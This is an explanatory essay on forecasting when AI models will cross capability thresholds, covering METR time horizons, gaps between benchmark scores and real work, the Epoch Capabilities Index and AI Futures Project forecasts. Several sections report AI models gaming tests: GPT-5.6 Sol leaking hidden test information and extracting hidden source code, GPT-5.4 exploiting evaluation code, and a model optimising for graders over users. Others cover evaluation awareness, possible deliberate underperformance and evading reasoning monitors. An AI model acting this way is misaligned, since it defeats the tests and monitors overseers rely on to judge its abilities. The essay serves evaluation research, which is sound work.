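SWE-bench is a widely used set of programming problems from real open-source projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In a March 2026 note listed in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed these tests.

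If a model passes the tests on 80% of the problems, maintainers would accept its work on about 40%, by these figures. In practice, a maintainer can ask for improvements instead of rejecting a change outright, so the first version isn't always final. And an attacker might not care whether his code is easy to maintain, as long as it works.

METR also ran a randomised trial in 2025, in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI models from early that year, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a machine-written summary. The developers were slower on projects they knew, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the same period, could complete hour-long test tasks with a 50% success rate.

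By February 2026 METR had new data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up. But the trial had stopped producing reliable results, and the real speed-up was probably larger than the raw data indicated. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help with that work. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, AI saves 25% of the total time, but if the developer keeps back every task that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time one task takes no longer measures how much they get done.

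The change from a slowdown to a speed-up is some evidence that real usefulness has risen along with test scores. But it can't show whether usefulness has risen as fast as the scores, because METR has no reliable figure for the speed-up.

Some of the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 resemble parts of AI research, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who graded the designs found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026).

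METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently clear the bar even if nobody at METR wants to use it. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from grades like these, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even a score built from many benchmarks can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's finished work. The employee standard is demanding, however, and a model that falls short of it could still be useful to a researcher or a criminal.

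In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi gives a similar account of GPT-6.2 Astra, based on users' reactions. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and instead produces what an AI grader would rate highly. If so, automatic scoring would miss much of the problem.

### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

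The best evidence on real work over time comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which tracks how coding agents perform on tasks from OpenAI's researchers. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

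A second post in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gave rates for what agents finish on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian report on the same post, also gives success rates of 72% for technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. The lowest rate was 25%, for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

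These are real tasks, but they aren't a random sample of research. Researchers presumably hand over work they expect an agent to manage, and they still choose the research priorities. But some requests may be unclear or impossible, and failing one of those may not mean the agent lacks ability.

METR's formula turns OpenAI's success rates into rough horizons. Take the geometric midpoint of each bracket, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, and fit the curve through the two points for each month:

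| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure of 2 hours 13 minutes is far below the horizons of the best models on METR's tasks. If GPT-6 Astra has a 40-hour horizon on those tasks, as the press has reported, the gap is about 18-fold, or 17 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

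Whether that gap is growing depends on which horizon one uses. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, not far below the 3.4-fold growth that a four-month doubling time would produce, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Agents got much better at tasks they usually fail, but the curve became flatter, so they were still almost as far from being reliable on tasks of about an hour.

### Is the gap growing?

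Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that it is, using the 80% horizon. His rule of thumb is that, among models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. He uses this rule to estimate how the newest models would do on METR's tasks, then compares the estimates with records from inside two companies.

Naam estimates that the real 80% horizon in OpenAI's data is about 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. The horizons he derives from the index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. If those gaps stayed constant, they would delay the date by 20 to 21 months. Naam recognizes that exponential growth can close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, so his stronger claim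 is about the growth rate. He says that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the test trend predicts. Google has published data for only one period, so its growth rate can't be measured.

The gap between test scores and real ability could plausibly grow because companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and works best where a program can check them. Coding and mathematics have gained most from it. METR's original tasks also need a program to check them, so test scores could rise quickly while the ability to choose a research direction, which takes months to judge, improves more slowly.

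Some of the gap Naam finds may come from a difference in whose working time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam says specialists might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect a specialist's time, this difference alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. But this difference would stay roughly constant from month to month, so it doesn't explain slow growth.

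A change in the tasks could explain the growing gap. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the tasks they give agents as the models improved. If they now assign harder problems that would still take a person 3 hours, the success rate at 3 hours will rise less than the models' ability. The gap will then appear to grow even if the models are improving just as quickly at any fixed set of real tasks.

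The 80% horizon is also fragile because, in the calculation above, it lies well outside the two brackets that the curve passes through, so small errors in the slope move it a long way. If one in ten requests were impossible for anyone, leaving those requests out would change the doubling time of the 80% horizon from about 19 months to about 9, but that of the 50% horizon only from 5 months to 4.4. Naam works from a more detailed series and says that his adjustments don't alter his overall conclusions. Still, a trend whose slope halves or doubles with one assumption is a weak basis for forecasting a date several years away.

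The other side of Naam's comparison is a projection rather than a measurement. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, while Naam's figures imply about 9 hours for OpenAI's later models. The rule connecting the index to horizons may not hold for models that METR's suite can barely measure.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the recent evidence the opposite way. He relies on METR's study of Anthropic, which includes unreleased models and finds capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate. But that rate comes from an index of benchmark results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam's objection is to exactly that step from checkable tasks to real ones, so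 a faster rise in the index can't answer him.

Many kinds of evidence show a large gap between test scores and real ability. The evidence that the gap is growing comes mainly from a few months at one company, and mainly from the 80% horizon. To find out whether it is growing, a developer would have to run every new model on a fixed set of real tasks and have people judge the results. Comparing success rates on whatever tasks staff happened to assign each month would not be enough.

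The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate matters for each threshold. An attacker who can retry unnoticed gets most of what he needs from an unreliable model. A company that wants agents to do weeks of research unattended needs a more reliable one, since errors in early steps can spoil later ones. According to OpenAI's figures, the danger from such attackers has been approaching nearly as fast as the trend on METR's chart, while the danger from unattended research has been approaching much more slowly.

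### When a test scores a model too low

A test can also miss ability that a model has. Outside evaluators usually have little time. METR, for example, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. Results also depend on the tools evaluators connect to the model, which is presumably why OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding system, Codex, for the test of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. So far, the measured effect of tools on time horizons has been small. METR's change of testing software shortened o3's horizon by about a sixth, which equals about one month of progress if horizons double every four months.

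Computing budgets may matter more, because METR limits how much text a model can produce in a test, while a company can let its agents run as long as it likes. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. Few criminals could afford that, but when the threshold concerns automated AI research, the developer itself is the user to worry about, so a test on a modest budget can understate what its models do inside the company.

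Tests of what a model does alone also don't account for a person who may be guiding it. OpenAI's September figures show how often people keep a long task from failing by intervening. An attacker can do the same, so a model that fails to finish an operation by itself may still succeed with help from someone who knows when to correct it. Low rates of unaided success are therefore less reassuring for a developer.

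Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes a different kind of error. METR writes that AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested and behave better during tests, so their good behaviour may not continue after release. In a test of ability, an aware model could instead deliberately perform below its best and so stay under a threshold. METR has improved its automated monitors for catching models that do this, and has begun to study how well models can reason about tampering with an evaluation.

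The problem seems to be getting worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reviews OpenAI's safety report on the two models, which found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Those monitors are one way to tell whether a model is holding back, so a low score is harder to trust if they are unreliable.

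thezvi notes that the new models did slightly worse on some high-level biology tests, and worries that they may have been underperforming on purpose. A small drop could just as easily be noise, or a side effect of training that concentrated on other skills. None of these findings shows how much ability awareness has hidden, so there is no factor g to put into the formula. A constant amount of hidden ability would bring the date forward by a fixed number of months. If newer models hid more of it, the test trend would flatten while real ability went on rising.

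### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

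METR has to decide how to count such attempts, and Sol's result depended almost entirely on that decision. R&D World reports the three results. The last column converts the differences into months, assuming one doubling every four months.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | none |
| Discard | 71 hours | 11 months |
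| Count as successes | over 270 hours | at least 18 months |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol appears about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. If cheating counts as success, Sol's time horizon is almost seven working weeks. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most depends on. The resulting interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

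The usual rule of counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting every cheat as a success overstates its ability as an engineer, since it may have copied an answer it could never have worked out. The choice is less obvious for a cyber threshold, because extracting hidden source code from a system meant to protect it is close to the skill such a threshold covers. A developer who records these attempts only as failures therefore misses a warning.

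The evaluator's choices also affect how often a model cheats. METR believes the prompts in its testing software can change the rate, so another evaluator might find less cheating in the same model.

The choice of rule mattered less earlier in the year. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reports that METR found a horizon for GPT-5.4 of 5.7 hours under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and 13 hours if exploiting the test code counted as success. That difference is equivalent to about 5 months of progress. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon doubled once if cheating counts as failure, but went through more than four doublings if it counts as success. Two models can't establish a trend, and Sol's 270-hour horizon under the second rule is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. But if newer models keep cheating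 more, the choice of rule will change the slope of a developer's plot of horizons as well as its starting point.

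## From a trend line to a date

Once a developer has decided how to score its models, it can turn a time horizon into a date with one line of arithmetic. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, they will reach a longer target on

date = today + D × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

where D is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target.

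A task that takes a skilled person a month is about 167 hours of work (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year). In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was at least 16 hours. The month-long task is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or about 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every 4 months, models will complete such tasks half the time after 13.5 months, in June 2027. The wait is about 12 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and 24 months if it is 7.

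The starting value is uncertain too, because the 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table gives the wait in months for each combination.

| Doubling time | Starting from 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 15.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| 4 months | 17.2 | 13.5 | 6.4 |
| 7 months | 30.1 | 23.7 | 11.2 |

With a 4-month doubling time, the interval alone spreads the date from November 2026 to October 2027.

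A later starting point gives much the same central date. The press figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours in September 2026, is just over two doublings short of a month, which points to May 2027. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a similar estimate, 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours. But Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than measuring it on long tasks, so it adds little to what METR already knew.

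An error in the starting horizon shifts every forecast by the same number of months, but an error in the doubling time shifts later dates by more. A task that takes a working year (2,000 hours) is seven doublings away from a 16-hour task, so the wait is 28 months if the doubling time is 4 months and 49 months if it is 7 months.

The choice of horizon matters more than either error. The next table applies the formula to METR's tasks and to the rough horizons calculated earlier from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks.

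| Horizon | Starting value | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 16 hours, May 2026 | 4 months | June 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 4 hours, May 2026 | 4 months | February 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 50% success | 2 hours 13 minutes, October 2026 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes, October 2026 | 19 months | 2041 |

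The last row is a poor basis for planning because it extends seven months of data over almost fifteen years. If one in ten of the requests at OpenAI was impossible for anyone, its date moves from 2041 to about 2033. Even the first and third rows, which both use a 50% success rate and similar doubling times, give dates almost two years apart.

### Which stretch of the past to extend

The doubling time depends on where the data begin. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three different values calculated from the same results. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) explores what would follow from an extreme case, the jump to Mythos Preview, which implies a doubling time of about a month.

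| Data window | Doubling time | Wait from 16 hours to 167 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 22 months |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 15 months |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 10 months |
| About two months of early 2026 | about 30 days | 3 months |

METR calculated its three values before the correction of March 2026, which would make the shorter doubling times somewhat longer.

A long window averages out the noise in individual measurements, but it may mix periods in which companies trained their models differently. Around 2024 they began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If that changed the pace of progress, data from 2019 are a poor basis for predicting progress in 2027.

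Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tests this by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the measures, including METR's 50% horizon, had sped up compared with a single straight trend from 2023 onward. Two straight lines with different slopes described those three best. For the horizon, plotted on a logarithmic scale, that means one steady doubling time followed by a shorter one. This supports using the more recent window, although a good fit to one change of slope doesn't help predict the next.

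Very short windows also fail, because uncertainty in a single measurement can greatly change the estimated doubling time. If a developer used only the last two points on METR's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026 and Mythos Preview at 16 hours in May, the estimate would be about 7 months. But if Mythos Preview's horizon is actually 55 hours, the top of its interval, the doubling time is 6 weeks, and if it is 8.5 hours, horizons have shrunk.

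*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how quickly a forecast grows with a one-month doubling time. Starting from an estimate of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, monthly doubling for the rest of 2026 gives 87 × 2⁷ = 11,136 hours, or more than five working years. If the same trend continued, models would be able to do 300-year tasks by mid-2027. The post warns that the doubling time may not stay constant.

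### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a forecaster a trend that doesn't depend on a few long software tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the formula

score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope α depends on how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place all of them on one scale, even two models that never took the same test. When models saturate an easy benchmark, harder ones can measure further progress, so the index can keep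 rising.

The formula has no term for dates or computing power. Even so, the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). One unit is roughly the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

To put this into hours, Ho and colleagues matched the capability scores with METR's horizons and found that

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

fits fairly well (R² = 0.85). A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so it doubles about every 4 months. The ends of the interval give 3.4 and 5 months. (The main text of the paper gives "around 5 months", but its own footnote works out at 4.)

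Ho and colleagues also extended the line three years, to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, and gave the matching horizon as 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula converts a score of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours. At a 4-month doubling time, this 4.2-fold difference shifts a forecast date by more than 8 months, so anyone who uses a forecast in weeks needs to check which kind of week it means.

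Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the best models at 161 points and the growth rate at 15 points a year. Under Naam's rule, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so this rate implies three doublings a year, or one every 4 months.

The two trends therefore agree, but neither independently confirms the other, because both conversions rely on METR's horizons. The index also describes each model with one number, even though a model can be stronger at some tasks than at others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on a benchmark of coding problems than its overall capability predicts, and several Claude models do worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. A developer whose threshold concerns software could therefore get a date that is too late from the general index.

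By November 2026, it was still unclear from the index whether progress was speeding up again. Marcus pointed out in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that Mythos Preview was not far off the ECI trend, even though it stood out on METR's chart. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone can be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's study of the company rule that reading out. In either case, a developer has to base its plans on its own unreleased models.

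### Will the line bend?

A straight line on METR's chart already represents exponential growth. Some forecasters expect the doubling time itself to shrink. The most familiar reason is that AI could speed up AI research, so better models would arrive sooner and speed it up further.

Another reason is that an AI that could do everything a human engineer can do, however long the job, would have an infinite horizon. If models reach that point after a finite amount of further improvement, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any fixed doubling time allows.

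In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, explains how time horizons might shoot up without much improvement in the underlying models. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to split, and projects that take years of labour nearly always consist of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might divide up a large project while others worked on the pieces, and together they could keep going on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

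Other forecasters expect growth to slow. When companies began to train reasoning models, they used a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could increase that amount tenfold at modest cost. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, another tenfold increase requires a computing budget several times larger. These forecasters see the fast growth since 2024 as a one-off gain, after which the doubling time should return to about 7 months. The gain would still be large, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every 7 months.

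Rising running costs could slow growth as well. Models often do better when they can produce more text on a problem, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this was the main source of recent progress. But the extra text makes every task more expensive to run, and at some point a person is cheaper. Marcus attributes many of the recent gains to tools around the model, such as code interpreters and automatic checks. If he is right, we can't use past gains from larger models to predict how long this kind of progress will last. Spending also can't grow faster every year, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration.

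So far the slowdown is a prediction. According to Infobae, METR looked for obstacles inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 and saw no sign of a major one in algorithms, computing power or data within the next 12 months. METR said it had no confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study.

The shape of the curve matters much more for a distant target than for a near one. The waits below all assume a starting point of 16 hours and an initial doubling time of 4 months. In the slowing case, the doubling time lengthens to 7 months after a year. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

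| Target | Steady | Slowing | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 13.5 months | 14.7 months | 12 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 40 months | 21 months |

The three cases give dates less than 3 months apart for the month-long task and 19 months apart for the year-long task. In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A developer can therefore leave this dispute open if the threshold is near, but has to take a position if the threshold corresponds to a year of work.

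### Forecasting the automation of coding

The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts and scenarios, has built the most detailed public model for turning trends into dates. One of the model's milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group originally estimated the date by extending the trend in METR's horizon to the length an automated coder would need. It now considers this method weak. In its August update, it says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend upward. The model now combines the horizon with the leading AI company's revenue and with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI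 companies.

All three authors give uplift the most weight. They assume that uplift minus one, the part of the speed that comes from AI, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three, put present uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

from August 2026, or about May 2028. The full model has more moving parts, such as the growth of computing power and the time needed to retrain models with new methods, but the simple version shows what the date depends on.

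| Present uplift | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift of an automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | mid-2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | spring 2030 |

The first row uses Anthropic employees' survey estimates of their own speed-up, which are probably too high, and a growth rate that Kokotajlo derived from such surveys. The third row keeps Kokotajlo's own inputs but takes the automated coder's uplift from the full model. The last row uses the bottom of the range in METR's study of developers, which METR considers too low. Uplift measures what the forecast is about more directly than the horizon does, but nobody has measured current uplift well, and that uncertainty alone moves the date by years.

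For revenue, the group starts from a past pattern in which revenue grew tenfold for every 15-point rise on the ECI. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge in the update that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. The agreement between the methods is some evidence that his beliefs are consistent, and weaker evidence that they are correct.

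Co-authors Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland adjusted the results for what the model might have missed. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. Lifland also moved his dates later, partly because the model assumes that good training data will keep pace with better algorithms. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

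In November the group moved its dates much earlier, after METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. In the new forecast, which Zvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, all of the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments slow development substantially. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against any plan that works only if the decisive events happen that year.

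METR's estimate was the largest reason for the change. It covers one company and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so a later revision could move the forecast back a long way. AI Futures Project's dates have already moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than its previous model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had released its new task suite. A company that had scheduled its safeguards by the model's December 2025 dates would have had to bring the work forward twice within a year.

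### How earlier forecasts have turned out

The group's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) listed later median arrival dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033, and most of its ranges ran beyond 2050. Still, 2027 was among the most likely single years in all the model-based forecasts.

The scenario's forecast for time horizons was too steep at first. It projected a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that compared the forecast with METR's results. Claude Opus 4.5, the record holder at that time, reached 27 minutes, according to The Decoder. A few months later, METR's chart had Mythos Preview at about 4 hours. Part of that jump may be noise, since METR had also changed its tasks, but on these figures the scenario was early by months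 rather than years.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Security also appeared to lag the scenario, in which the leading company reaches security level SL3 by mid-2026. That level is meant to keep out criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The group doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached it, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents. By November, however, AI's speed-up of research was 5 months ahead of the scenario, on METR's estimate.

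Cotra's forecast quickly failed in the other direction. On 14 January 2026 she predicted what the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Starting from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5, the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year would have given just under 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

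In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take the number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and four of them reliably. She no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later, and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

If the press figure for Astra is right, models had reached her original 80th percentile by September. The revised guess may still turn out too high. Starting from 16 hours in May, a 4-month doubling time gives about 60 hours by the end of December, and reaching 100 hours by then would require doubling about every 3 months. METR has too few long tasks to settle the matter.

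A narrower forecast has a clearer result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. The researchers' median prediction, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When they tested Astra in autumn 2026, they estimated 15 to 40 minutes. Even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above the level they had predicted for 2028. This ability matters for safeguards because a developer can't monitor reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

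Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found. Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of fast progress, had given the speed-up in the trends about a 4% chance.

Broad forecasts of AI's real-world abilities have more often been too early than too late. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for doubting this forecast. The period hasn't quite ended, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing only about a third of the research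 tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* path overestimates the length of real tasks that models can do by a factor of more than 100. The comparison is partly unfair, since Kokotajlo and his colleagues defined their time horizons by METR's tasks and warned that performance on real work might lag behind.

In 2026, forecasts of scores on tasks that a program can check were mostly too low, while forecasts of general ability in real work were mostly too high. The sample is small, and the forecasts aren't independent, because the forecasters read one another's work and extrapolate from much the same data. A run of forecasts that were too low during one burst of progress is also weak evidence that the next forecast will be too low.

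Some slower forecasts have held up well. When Lifland worked on *AI 2027*, the group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and in August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. A slow forecast for reliable work can be consistent with a fast one for occasional success. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, models will have a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days.

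## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

A model that speeds up AI research makes developers reach all their later thresholds sooner, while one that can break into networks brings only that danger nearer. If models can complete 16-hour tasks half the time, and this time horizon doubles every 4 months, they would complete month-long tasks half the time in 13.5 months. If the pace of progress doubled today, they would reach that point in less than 7 months. A safeguard that takes 9 months to build would then be over 2 months late, instead of ready with more than 4 months to spare.

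Faster research also shortens the warning that a test gives. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy lasts a little over nine months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the pace doubles, to a hundredfold a year, the buffer lasts less than five months. AI may speed up work on safeguards too, but perhaps not by as much. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, warned investors that its models could improve faster than it can develop, test and install safety and security measures.

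### How Anthropic and OpenAI define the threshold

AI research acceleration is the factor by which using AI speeds up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic sets its threshold at a factor of two, which is reached when AI enables the company to make two years' worth of progress in one year.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level requires either fully automated AI research or progress fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

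A company could meet OpenAI's High level without coming close to Anthropic's threshold, because giving every researcher an extra engineer doesn't double the pace of progress if the researchers are mostly waiting for computing time or don't know what to try next.

Anthropic's definition is more useful for scheduling safeguards, because a developer can put a factor of two straight into a forecast, but it is much harder to apply. The developer has to know how fast it is progressing now, how fast it progressed before, and how fast it would be progressing without AI, which nobody can observe. Measuring a rate of progress also takes many months, whereas testers can find out in a week or two whether a model can exploit a software flaw. By the time a developer has a full year of data showing that it made two years of progress, the extra year's progress has already happened.

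### Tests, surveys and lines of code

Developers began by giving models pieces of research work, such as making a training program run faster, and comparing the results with what a skilled engineer could do. Failing such tasks is good evidence that a model can't replace researchers, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can, since research also involves choosing the problem and noticing when a result is wrong. Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated by February 2026, so the company could no longer tell from a high score whether a model's ability was slightly or far above what the tests could measure.

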